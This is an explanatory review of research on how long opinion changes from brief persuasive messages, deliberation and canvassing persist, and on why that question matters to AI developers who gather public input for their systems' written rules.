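# How long opinion changes from brief deliberation last

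## How a lasting change of opinion is measured, and why AI design raises the question

People often answer a political or moral question differently after reading about it or discussing it with others. To find out how long the difference lasts, researchers ask the same people the same question again days, months or even years later. Political scientists and psychologists have done most of this work, largely to learn whether an advertisement or a news story still has an effect by the time people vote. Most survey experiments don't include such follow-ups. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) describes the usual experiment as fitting the background questions, the message and the outcome questions into a few minutes.

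Companies that build AI systems now have their own reason to ask how long opinions last, because they write down how their systems should behave and some of them ask the public for help. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company had about 1,000 people rank possible chatbot answers and then revised its written rules. Stanford hosts forums where several AI companies jointly seek the public's views on AI agents. A developer might bring a few hundred people together for an hour to discuss whether a chatbot should argue for any political position a user requests, record their answers at the end, and train a system to follow the majority. That system, or a successor trained on the same record, may still be in use a year later, when the participants may no longer give the same answers.

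Answers to a single questionnaire do not show whether an opinion will last a few days or a decade. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its exercise, saying that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time and that better ones would need more time for deliberation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes asking people once as the standard way of building moral preferences into AI.

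### Sessions, persuasion and deliberation

A brief session is a single exposure to arguments or discussion that lasts from a few minutes to a few hours, such as reading an opinion article, spending an evening in a discussion group or talking with a chatbot for ten minutes. A session may involve persuasion or deliberation. In persuasion, someone picks a conclusion beforehand and tries to move people towards it. In deliberation, people weigh reasons for and against, usually alongside others who disagree with them, and nobody fixes the conclusion in advance. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) emphasises that when people change their minds through deliberation, they do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. The boundary is not sharp, because one eloquent member of a discussion group can turn deliberation into persuasion without anyone planning it.

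The best-known formal version is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions from those groups to competing experts and political leaders. At the end they answer the original survey again. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, took the results as evidence that ordinary people can deliberate, and that they benefit from it without becoming biased or polarised. These polls are a useful comparison for brief sessions because if opinions formed over a weekend fade, there is less reason to trust opinions formed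 in an hour.

The lab presents the changed answers as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% before the event to 78% after it. Both surveys took place close to the event. The basic format has no third survey, so it cannot show where opinion settled after the participants went home.

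In AI design, participants' answers end up in a value specification, which is a written set of principles or a dataset of people's preferences that developers use to shape a system's behaviour. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its AI, Claude. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, discusses such documents in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards the document, tests them against it, and has revised it substantially since the first version in 2024. A mistaken record of people's views does less harm if it is corrected in six months than if it is permanent, but revision helps here only if somebody asks the participants again. OpenAI lists public feedback, problems found internally, policy changes and new products as recurring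 causes of revision, but not repeat surveys of earlier participants.

### The standard design and the retained share

A study of persistence needs at least three measurements and two groups. Participants answer questions before the session, right after it, and in a later follow-up. A control group answers the same questions at the same times but attends no session, or one on an unrelated subject. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that any initial differences between the groups are due to chance.

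Suppose 40% of the session group agree with a proposal beforehand, 50% right after the session, and 44% at the follow-up. In the control group, the figures are 40%, 40% and 41%.

| | Before | Right after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session group | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Control group | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Effect of the session | – | 10 | 3 |

The immediate effect is the change in the session group minus the change in the control group: (50 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 10 points. The later effect is (44 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 3 points. The retained share is the later effect divided by the immediate one:

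retained share = [(T₂ − T₀) − (C₂ − C₀)] / [(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)]

Here T stands for the session group, C for the control group, and 0, 1 and 2 for the three surveys. The result is 3/10, or 30%. Without the control group, a researcher would have counted 4 of the original 10 points as lasting and reported 40%. The extra point came from something that also changed the opinions of people who never attended.

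Coppock's 18 experiments, which include 60 comparisons between a message and a control, are a good model of this design. Most participants spent five to ten minutes on the first survey, which included the message, and answered only the outcome questions again about ten days later. Sixteen of the experiments had no baseline survey. This is acceptable because random assignment makes T₀ and C₀ equal on average, so they drop out of the formula.

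The retained share is a ratio, so estimates of it are unreliable when the immediate effect, its denominator, is small. In one of Coppock's experiments, participants answered a question that brought either their ethnic group or their shared nationality to mind, and then gave their views on taxes for education. The immediate effect was slight. The estimated retained share was 99%, but its standard error was 114 percentage points, so the true share could be far lower or higher. The retained share can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. It exceeds 100% if an effect grows over time, and it is negative if the session group ends up on the other side of the control group.

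Many older studies used a worse measure than the ratio, asking only whether the later effect was statistically significant. Coppock cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a message moved opinion by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later, when about half the sample had come back. The later figure did not differ significantly from either zero or 0.71, so the data fitted complete decay and complete persistence about equally well. The 3-point difference in the example above is also uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, a simple comparison of 44% with 41% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

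### Why one follow-up cannot fix the shape of the decay

A developer who wants to know how much of an opinion change will remain after a year will rarely wait that long, and will be tempted to extrapolate from a shorter study. If a session shifts opinion by 10 points immediately and 5 points remain after ten days, the estimate for one year depends almost entirely on the curve fitted to those two points.

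Under exponential decay, an effect loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. A 10-point effect with a half-life of ten days is 10 × 2^(−t/10) after t days, which leaves 1.25 points on day 30 and less than a billionth of a point after a year. Under a power curve, the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve 10 × (1 + t)^(−0.289) also passes through 5 points on day 10, but it leaves 3.7 points on day 30 and 1.8 after a year. It reaches 2.5 points on day 120, and the next halving takes more than three further years. A single half-life therefore describes the whole of an exponential curve but only the first halving of a power curve.

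A third possibility is that the change in opinion shrinks at first and then levels off above zero. Coppock surveyed readers of newspaper opinion articles after 10 days and again after 30, found that the change hardly shrank between the two surveys, and called the pattern a "hockey stick".

| Days since the session | Exponential | Power curve | Floor at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
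| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 120 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 365 | practically 0 | 1.8 | 5 |

The choice of curve also affects estimates from real data. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied television advertising in the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers used interviews with some 12,000 people, each interviewed once, on different days of the campaign, and matched them to the advertisements that had run in their area over the previous six weeks. Single interviews avoid the problem of people dropping out before a follow-up, but the comparison depends on statistical controls rather than random assignment. The estimated half-life of an advertisement's effect was 11 days with an exponential curve and 2 days with a power curve fitted to the same data. Hill and colleagues preferred curves with a fast early drop, partly because they had first compared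 recent and older advertisements in rough blocks of days, without assuming any formula, and had seen a steep fall followed by a long flat stretch.

Memory research also supports the power curve. *On the Form of Forgetting* (Wixted and Ebbesen, 1991) compared six formulas for forgetting, using data on people recalling words, people recognising faces and pigeons matching a sample after a delay. A power function fitted best in every case. It is unclear how far this applies to opinions, because a person can forget every argument in a leaflet and keep the opinion they formed while reading it. Hill and colleagues knew of no comparable study of formulas for the decay of persuasion.

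More follow-ups help show which curve fits. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* draws on five surveys of the same people and measures effects for up to ten weeks. But the later measurements also have to be precise. On day 30, the exponential and power curves in the table differ by about 2.5 points. A study would need more than 6,000 people in each group, all still responding after a month, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap in a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers. Few studies come close to that size. A forecast for next year based on a single follow-up at ten days therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

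### What can go wrong between the surveys

Some participants drop out before the follow-up. If they do so at random, the study only loses precision, but if one side drops out more than the other, the result can be biased. Suppose 100 people attend a session, 50 for a proposal and 50 against. All 50 supporters return for the follow-up, but 25 opponents don't because they disliked the event. Support is now 50 out of 75, or 67%, though nobody has changed their mind. If the control group loses supporters and opponents at equal rates, the whole rise looks like an effect of the session. This problem is called differential attrition, and studies can lose enough participants to make it a serious risk. One experiment on partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) began with 7,393 people and had 4,526 in the third survey, two weeks later. Of the 1,410 people who took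 part in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 132 passed the attention checks and completed all five sessions.

Coppock's remedy is to compute the immediate effect only from people who also answer the follow-up, so that both parts of the ratio describe the same participants. If the immediate effect was 10 points among everyone but 6 points among those who later returned, and 3 points remain at the follow-up, then the returners kept half of their change. Dividing by the effect among everyone would give 30%. The method still assumes that the message did not influence who came back, and its result applies only to the kind of people who do.

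Regression to the mean can look like decay. Someone whose usual answer is 7 out of 10 will occasionally say 9, and next time will probably say something closer to 7. If organisers pick out the participants who moved furthest during a session and report that they slid back, part of that slide would have happened anyway. The same applies to questions. In a poll with fifty items, a few will show very large changes, partly by chance, and those changes will look smaller at the follow-up even if no opinion faded. Organisers can guard against this by choosing the people and the questions before looking at the changes, and by applying the same rule to the control group.

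Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is easy to guess right after reading an argument. Ten days later the guess matters less. Such politeness inflates the immediate effect and makes real change look more fragile than it is. If 4 of the 10 points in the worked example were politeness that soon wore off, then 3 of the 6 genuine points survived. But if people remember what the researcher seemed to want, the politeness lasts too and looks like real change. Coppock tested for this in one experiment by giving half of the participants an additional article, and found a negligible difference.

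Taking a survey can itself affect people's later answers. A question can start someone thinking about a subject they had ignored, and a person who remembers ticking "agree" may tick it again to be consistent. A control group that answers every survey accounts for the first effect. To reduce the second, Coppock varied whether the answer options ran down the page or across it, and Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the details in their moral dilemmas and swapped the left and right positions of the two patients. Experiments with chatbots need another precaution because talking to a machine might change people's views about machines, whatever the subject. Hewitt and colleagues therefore had their control group chat with the same AI models about travel.

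Elections, scandals and other events during the year can also change opinions. Subtracting the control group's change removes whatever moves both groups equally, like the single point in the control row of the example. It cannot remove the effect of an event that works differently on people who attended, such as a news story that only they now notice. A control group also cannot show why an effect fades or lasts. Participants go home to friends, newspapers and feeds that may argue the other way, so a falling effect can mean that they forgot the arguments or that they met better ones. Baum and colleagues included this later exposure in one of their tests by assigning articles at random in the first survey and letting people choose their own reading in the second, because real audiences choose. Hill and colleagues note that an effect may last only because the same message keeps arriving.

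### A stable average can hide unstable people

All of these figures describe groups, so they can miss changes in individual opinions. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people agree with a proposal in May and 50 agree in June. Nobody may have changed their mind, or 20 supporters may have become opponents while 20 opponents became supporters. Only a record of each person's answers can distinguish the two cases.

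The retained share also does not show whether individual people kept their changes. In an extreme hypothetical case from Coppock, a message immediately moves half of the participants by one point, but this effect is gone later. The other half do not react at first and move by one point later. The average effect is half a point both times, so the retained share is 100%, even though nobody kept an initial change. Researchers cannot check for this directly because they cannot observe how the same person would have answered without the message.

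Averaging can also distort the shape of decay. Suppose half of a group loses its opinion change with a half-life of one day and the other half with a half-life of 100 days. Each person's change decays exponentially, but the group average falls from 10 points to 4.7 by day 10 and is still 4.1 on day 30, so it seems to level off. A researcher might conclude that everyone keeps a little of the change, when some people keep nearly all of it for a while and others keep none.

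Individual stability therefore has to be measured separately. Keswani and colleagues repeatedly gave people the same choices between two hypothetical kidney patients over several days. They define response stability as the fraction of times a person gave their most frequent answer to a case. Someone who picks patient A in eight out of ten showings scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, and someone who chooses by tossing a coin will score close to that.

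Individuals can change their answers often without moving the group average much. If everyone holds a fixed view but slips and gives the other answer one time in ten, 18% of people will change their answer between any two surveys, while the group's percentages will barely move. That may be tolerable for a developer who writes one set of default rules for all users, since the slips cancel out. It is much less tolerable for a system that learns a single user's values from one sitting, because there are no other people's answers to offset a slip. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention, but a count of changed answers does not distinguish between the two. Two people who both score 0.8 on stability may have changed their answers for different reasons.

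## Persuasive messages: how fast their effects fade and what slows the fading

Most studies that question people again after a session test one-way messages, such as an advertisement, a newspaper article or a sentence about where a politician stands. Participants don't argue with anyone, so these studies are an imperfect guide to the effects of discussion. But the fading is comparatively easy to measure, because everyone in a group receives the same message and the researchers know which way it should shift opinion.

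### Advertising fades within days

Hill and colleagues put the half-life of an advertisement's effect in the 2000 presidential race at about four days, which is between the figures their different curves gave. About 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. They found that advertising had no effect on the roughly 7% of people who said they watched no television news, which makes it less likely that the estimates reflect other campaign activity in the same areas.

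They repeated the exercise with 3,002 people in the 2006 midterm elections, most of whom were voting for a governor, a senator and a member of the House. The advertisements' effect had a half-life of only one to two days and was undetectable after about five. The initial effect, however, was larger than in the presidential race. If one candidate bought two viewings per household per day and the other bought one, the first gained about 2.5 percentage points from that day's advertising in these races, compared with 0.5 in the presidential race. Few of these races had much early advertising, so a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

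An opinion that fades within a week can still affect a decision made before then. Hill and colleagues compared county voting returns with local advertising in 2000 and found that advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. People voted on opinions that many of them would probably have lost soon afterwards. Similarly, an AI company that collects answers at the end of a session records people's opinions whether or not those opinions last.

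### Experiments find about half left after several days

Effects fade more slowly in experiments, where people read a message because a researcher asked them to. In Coppock's 18 experiments, an average of 44% of the initial effect remained after ten days, but the results varied widely. People who read research findings on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of their change in opinion. When a question presented gun control as a matter of either public safety or individual rights, the wording had a clear effect at first and none ten days later.

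Fifteen of the experiments used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Coppock also ran three of them on a nationally representative panel, and in two of those the panel kept much less of the effect than the Mechanical Turk participants did (12% against 49% for arguments about free trade, and 21% against 60% for senators' statements about public spending). Each gap is only about twice its standard error, so chance may explain them. Still, 44% could be too high for the general public.

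*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes the one experiment of the 18 in which the fading levelled off after ten days. In it, 3,567 Mechanical Turk workers read one of five published opinion articles, or none. The articles all argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax, and took two to four minutes to read. Immediately afterwards, readers were 0.43 to 0.92 points closer to the author's view on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained both after ten days, when 84% of the participants came back, and after thirty days, when 69% did.

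The authors summarise this as a shift of roughly 0.5 points that persists for at least a month. But the immediate effects on the main questions average 0.68 points, so if half of that survived, about a third of a point was left at the end, not half a point. A parallel experiment with some 2,200 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals found smaller immediate effects, which also fell by about half in ten days, so following policy for a living did not obviously slow the fading.

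Even a message with no argument can affect opinion for days. A party cue tells people where a party or its leader stands without giving reasons. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed American adults the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama on issues such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. The cue moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, 48% of the effect remained among the 773 people who answered both surveys, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval is 10% to 84%).

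The design also tested whether people merely repeat answers they remember. A random half of the participants saw the cues but gave no opinions in the first survey, so they had no earlier answers to recall. Three days later the cues had influenced them at least as much as the other half. Coppock had detected no party-cue effect after ten days, and Tappin and Hewitt suggest that the longer interval or less polarising politicians might explain the difference. But the results may not really differ, because Coppock's estimate of −3%, with a standard error of 48 percentage points, is compatible with half the effect surviving.

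The partisan-news experiments from the previous section show how erratic the results are when the immediate effects are small. The researchers randomly assigned people to news items from Fox News or MSNBC, or to an item about food. People who watched an MSNBC video in favour of breaking up large technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more of nine listed companies, on average, than the control group did. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47% of the original effect. A Fox News article reduced the number by 0.21, and this effect had almost disappeared after a week. In the experiment on marijuana, however, the estimated effect of a Fox News article was larger after two weeks than at the start. No outlet or format had consistently longer-lasting effects.

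The climate study *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one message with three. A single message kept 32% of its effect after a week.

| Message | Participants | Time since message | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV advertising, 2000 presidential race (Hill and colleagues) | about 12,000, interviewed once | 4 days | half |
| TV advertising, 2006 lower races (Hill and colleagues) | 3,002, interviewed once | 1–2 days | half |
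| Party leaders' positions (Tappin and Hewitt) | 773 | 3 days | 48% |
| MSNBC video on technology companies | 1,830 at follow-up | 1 week | 47% |
| One climate message (*Repeated Messaging*) | 2,588 in the whole study | 1 week | 32% |
| 18 mixed experiments (Coppock) | varied | 10 days | 44% |
| Opinion articles (Coppock and colleagues) | 3,567 at the start | 10 and 30 days | about 50% both times |

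Several things could make the effects of advertising fade faster than those of articles. A television spot is short, people half-watch it, and the other side's spot soon follows. Coppock and colleagues accept that their figures may be an upper bound, because newspaper readers skip articles that look dull or disagreeable and participants in an experiment don't. An organised session is more like an experiment than a campaign in this respect, because the people who attend pay attention.

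Across the 60 comparisons in Coppock's experiments, the size of an immediate effect barely predicted how much of it lasted, and the advertising data suggest that larger effects fade faster. Organisers therefore can't assume that new opinions will last longest on the question where participants moved most.

### Why the effects fade

The simplest explanation for the fading is that people forget what they read. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. They studied "inoculation", which means warning people about a misleading claim or tactic before they meet it. In the first experiment, people read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and then saw a petition that misrepresented that consensus.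 The message had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations when the petition followed immediately, 0.38 (52% of the initial effect) when it came about eight days later, and 0.28 (38%) after 29 days. People who remembered more of the message resisted the petition better.

Memory and resistance could be linked only because attentive people do better at both. The booster experiment is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to different reminders. All treated groups first watched a video about emotionally manipulative language. Nine days later, some participants watched it again, some watched a refresher on how the tactic works, and others saw only a warning that misinformation is dangerous. After 29 days, the group without a reminder kept 78% of the original effect. The refresher group kept all of it, and the groups that rewatched the video or saw the warning kept about 86%.

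This favours memory over motivation, with two reservations. The warning didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment couldn't show what extra motivation would have done. And recognising a manipulative post is a skill that depends on remembering the lesson, whereas someone may still favour a flat tax long after forgetting every argument for it.

Hill and colleagues interpret their results using Hastie and Park's distinction between two ways of forming an opinion. People who expect to have to judge something keep a running tally as they listen, and they can remember the tally after forgetting the details. People who don't expect the question form an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and the most recent message comes to mind most easily. On this view, a message can change someone's answer for a few days without changing any stored opinion.

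The evidence on which process is more common is mixed. In experiments by Milton Lodge and co-authors, people read the positions of fictitious candidates and rated the candidates later. Their ratings reflected all the positions, including those they could no longer recall, which suggests a stored tally. But those participants read everything in one sitting. When Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks, the newest one dominated each week's rating. Hill and colleagues think answers built on the spot produced the steep early drop in their curve, and stored tallies produced the small effect that remained. They didn't measure either process directly, so the curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

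Arguments heard in a session are easiest to recall right after it ends. If many participants build their answers from those arguments, an exit survey measures their opinions when they are least typical.

### Information, framing and facts that outlast opinions

Another explanation concerns the message. Framing presents a familiar issue so that one aspect of it seems more important, while information gives people something they did not know. Coppock expected information to last longer, and explains why with a simple model in which an opinion is a weighted sum of considerations:

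opinion = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is a consideration, such as cost or fairness, and each w is the weight a person gives it. A frame might raise the weight on cost from 0.5 to 0.8. If the weight slips back to 0.6 in ten days, a third of the effect is left. Information adds a new consideration. If its weight starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.2, two thirds of the effect is left. Coppock chose these numbers to illustrate his hypothesis that a new consideration keeps its weight better than an old one keeps a temporary boost, so they are not evidence for it. The model would also explain why the effect levelled off among readers of opinion articles, who would first give a new argument too much weight and then settle on a lower one.

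To test the theory, Coppock sorted the 18 experiments by whether he expected their effects to persist weakly, moderately or strongly. On average, the weak group kept 18% of its initial effect, the moderate group 34%, and the strong group, which he expected to work mainly by informing people, 58%. The order matches his prediction, but the support is weaker than it looks because he registered only ten of his predictions in advance, and none of the five "strong" ones. For one of those five, he already knew that the original experiment had found a lasting effect.

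The averages also give more weight to precise experiments, so the 18% comes largely from a single study in which people learned what most economists thought about five policies. Only 15% of that effect lasted. Coppock counted the message as a cue to the "correct" answer but acknowledged that it also told people something new. The theory is much less convincing if the message is classified as information.

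People can also remember new facts after the opinions those facts prompted have faded. *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift* (Dowling, Henderson and Miller, 2020) reports this pattern in a three-wave experiment. In terms of Coppock's model, people still hold the consideration but give it less weight. For example, someone may remember what a policy costs but no longer care much about the cost. The stored-tally theory predicts the reverse, that people keep the opinion and forget the facts. Both could happen, since some people form a judgment as they listen and others only learn the facts.

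A message can also change factual beliefs without changing opinions, even immediately afterward. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found that information about what scientists believe changed people's own beliefs about the climate in the short run, but did not increase their support for policy action or their willingness to donate to climate causes. Changes in factual beliefs can last, even on a partisan subject. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found, in an experiment with 871 Republicans shortly before the 2024 election, that accurate information raised their trust in American elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. The effects persisted two weeks later, after the vote.

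Organisers therefore can't use a quiz in place of a second opinion survey, because participants who still remember the contents of the briefing a month later may have returned to their old view of what should be done.

### Effortful thinking and the pull of old opinions

The best-known theory of lasting attitude change is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through by testing its claims, connecting them with what one already knows, and working out what follows. People do this when a subject engages them, and otherwise rely on surface features such as the number of arguments or the speaker's credentials. Petty and Cacioppo argued that opinions formed with effort are more likely to enter long-term memory and so last longer.

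If they are right, a session that makes people think should change opinions for longer than an advertisement does, but there is little direct evidence. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had faded after 21 days. It lasted only among the small number who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. Those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, so enjoying thinking may not be why the change lasted. A review by Petty and two co-authors found that attitudes formed with effort last longer, but Hill and colleagues point out that it covers few studies, some with validity problems.

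Older laboratory work comes closer to a real test, because the experimenters controlled what people did with the message. In the 1960s and 1970s they asked participants to write down their reactions, confronted them with what their views implied about their values, or played them the message several times. These methods often made the change last longer. Hill and colleagues are pessimistic about this result because ordinary political communication does nothing so heavy-handed. An organised session could use such methods, and asking people to write out their reasons takes only a few minutes.

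A last explanation for the fading is that most adults may already have settled opinions on most subjects, so their answers shift for a while and then return. Sociologists call this the settled dispositions model and contrast it with active updating, in which people revise their opinions as they learn new things. One analysis applied both models to more than 500 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that interviewed some people three times. Most of the answers fitted settled dispositions that people had developed before adulthood.

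This would explain why effects fade even when nobody argues back. But the survey tracked people through ordinary life without giving them a persuasive message, so it can't show how far a deliberate attempt at persuasion moves someone, or for how long. The opinion-article experiment seems to contradict the model, because half the effect remained at thirty days with no sign of further decline. The climate study fits the model more easily, since only 6% to 8% of participants remained persuaded eight weeks after the messages. The two studies differ in subject and in how they count persuasion, so they don't prove that the opinion-article effect would decline again after thirty days, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the remaining effect is permanent.

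These explanations are compatible over the first few weeks. Easy recall of a fresh message could account for the quick early loss, while new information and real effort could account for what remains after a few weeks. But they imply different outcomes over the following year. If people eventually return to settled opinions, the remaining effect should disappear too, and experiments that end after a month can't show whether it does.

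### Repeated messages

Repeating the message seems to have slowed the fading for a while in the climate study. Some participants received three messages instead of one, at intervals of two days or a week. The share of the effect left after a week was 83% with three messages, compared with 32% with one. However, three messages did not persuade people more than one did in absolute terms, and the advantage in durability had disappeared by eight weeks.

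In a study of news frames described in *Communication Currents*, people who read several articles with the same frame over two weeks were still influenced by it four weeks after the last one. A single article had some influence after two weeks but none after six. Repetition worked best on people with average political knowledge.

It is much harder to establish whether each exposure adds to the one before. In the marijuana experiment, the researchers gave some participants a second article from the same outlet a week after the first, but the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. They calculated that if the second article was as persuasive as the first, a proper test would need more than 12,000 people even in its simplest form, and over 36,000 with their full design.

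Repetition also makes claims seem truer, even when it adds no reason to believe them. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found that this happens about as much with claims people disagree with as with claims they accept. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, people who merely repeated a political rumour to themselves came to believe it more, and the effect was still there weeks later. If organisers remind participants of one side's arguments between a session and its follow-up, some of the persistence they measure may come from familiarity.

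It is less clear whether repetition can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research in which repeated climate messages made people who distrusted scientific authority tired and less willing to support climate measures, while people who trusted it became more willing. The five-wave climate study found no backlash and no difference between parties. Both findings may hold, because distrust of scientific authority is not the same as party affiliation.

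### When people choose what to read next

In most experiments the researcher supplies all the relevant reading, but outside experiments people look things up. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) examined what difference this makes, using the US debate over universal government health insurance. The 547 participants, a mix of students and other adults, took part in four weekly sessions. In the first week, some read articles favouring universal coverage because it would reduce inequality, and others read articles opposing it because of its cost. In the fourth week, each group read the opposite argument.

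The groups differed in what they were given to read during the two middle weeks. One group got only unrelated articles, on subjects such as 3-D films. Another got eight more articles with the argument from the first week. A third had fifteen minutes in each middle week to browse 35 articles, including four on each side of the cost and inequality debate, and could read any or none of them. The figures below are average support for universal coverage on a seven-point scale in the first and fourth weeks.

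| Reading in weeks two and three | Argument in favour first, then against | Argument against first, then in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| More of the first argument | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
| Participants' own choice | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

A control group that read nothing about health care stayed at about 4.9. Among participants who did unrelated reading, the latest argument had the stronger effect, and both groups ended up on the other side of the control group. When participants read the first argument repeatedly or chose their own articles, its effect mostly lasted, even though they had just read the case against it. Druckman and colleagues attribute this to biased searching, in which people whose opinion had just moved looked for articles that agreed with it and became surer of it as a result.

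The resistance was uneven among those who chose their own reading. People who began with the cost argument started about 1.2 points below the control group and finished 1.0 below. Those who began with the inequality argument started about 0.7 above and finished only 0.2 above. Each group had around 50 people, so such differences may be partly due to chance.

The experiment complicates the idea that effects fade when people encounter opposing messages and last when they don't, because people can also find their own reminders of the original message. The participants who chose their reading had more information available than the others and held more stable opinions, but the order in which they happened to encounter the arguments still determined their final opinions. Organisers who present one side first and then let people research the question at home could therefore produce lasting opinions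 that reflect the order of presentation. Presenting both sides at once avoids the problem. In the same experiment, people who read both arguments in the first week and unrelated articles afterwards scored 4.88 and later 4.98, practically the same as the control group.

### What one-way messages leave out

Unlike readers of an article, people in a discussion have to put their opinion into words, hear objections to it and reply. If effort makes opinions last, this should help, and the old experiments in which people wrote down their reactions suggest that it might. But a discussion also brings social pressure, and someone may agree with a confident neighbour and drop the view soon afterwards. An experiment with articles includes neither the extra thinking nor the extra pressure, so the share of opinion change that lasts could be higher or lower after a discussion.

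One-way messages also argue for a known position, so researchers can sensibly measure their effect by the average movement towards that position. A balanced discussion may move participants in opposite directions, and those changes can cancel out in the average. For instance, the people who read both health care arguments look unaffected on average, though some of them may have changed their minds.

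## Discussions between people that last minutes or hours

Most experiments on short conversations that include a later survey are about either canvassing, in which one person tries to persuade another, or meetings between supporters of rival parties, after which researchers ask how warmly each person feels towards the other side. Experiments in which a group weighs a policy together, as a developer might ask it to, less often include a later survey.

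### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens without criticising the answer, and swaps personal stories with the voter about relevant experiences, whereas a conventional canvasser recites arguments. The deep canvasser still has a conclusion in mind, so this is persuasion rather than deliberation, but the voter has to do some thinking aloud.

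In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Fifty-six canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes with voters. They told voters that the law might come up for a vote, asked for their opinion, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to use that memory to understand a transgender person's experience. Finally, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voters' minds. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead.

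The researchers invited everyone who had come to the door (501 people) to further surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, the canvassed voters were about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than the control group. They were still clearly more accepting at three months, when 385 people answered. The researchers presented the surveys as part of a general opinion study, with dozens of unrelated questions, and found no sign that anyone connected the surveys with the canvassers, so politeness is unlikely to explain the results.

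However, nobody surveyed these voters on the day of the discussion. If the effect dropped steeply at first, as the effect of advertising does, it did so before the first measurement. The experiment therefore can't give a retained share as defined so far, only the share of the effect at three days that remained later.

The effect on support for the law was harder to detect. In the first two surveys the groups did not differ. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group did not know the word "transgender", so from the six-week survey onwards they defined it in the question. Canvassed voters then supported the law by 0.36 points more than the control group on a seven-point scale, and by 0.30 points more at three months. The researchers had registered their suspicion before the six-week survey, which makes it more credible, but they have no earlier results from the question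 with the definition to compare with the later ones.

The finding needed repeating, partly because *Science* had published and then retracted an earlier article on canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven places. The control groups had brief conversations on unrelated subjects. The effects below are in standard deviations.

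| Conversation | Outcome | 1 week | 1 month | About 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, at the door (11 minutes) | Policy | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Transgender people, at the door (10.5 minutes) | Policy | 0.09 | 0.07 | no survey |
| | Prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | no survey |
| Transgender people, by phone (6.6 minutes) | Policy | 0.03 | 0.03 | no survey |
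| | Prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | no survey |

These effects are small. In the immigration experiment, canvassed voters strongly supported 33% of the listed policies (such as legal status for people brought to the country illegally as children), compared with 29% in the control group. The averages include people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who talked, the overall effect was 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in Miami.

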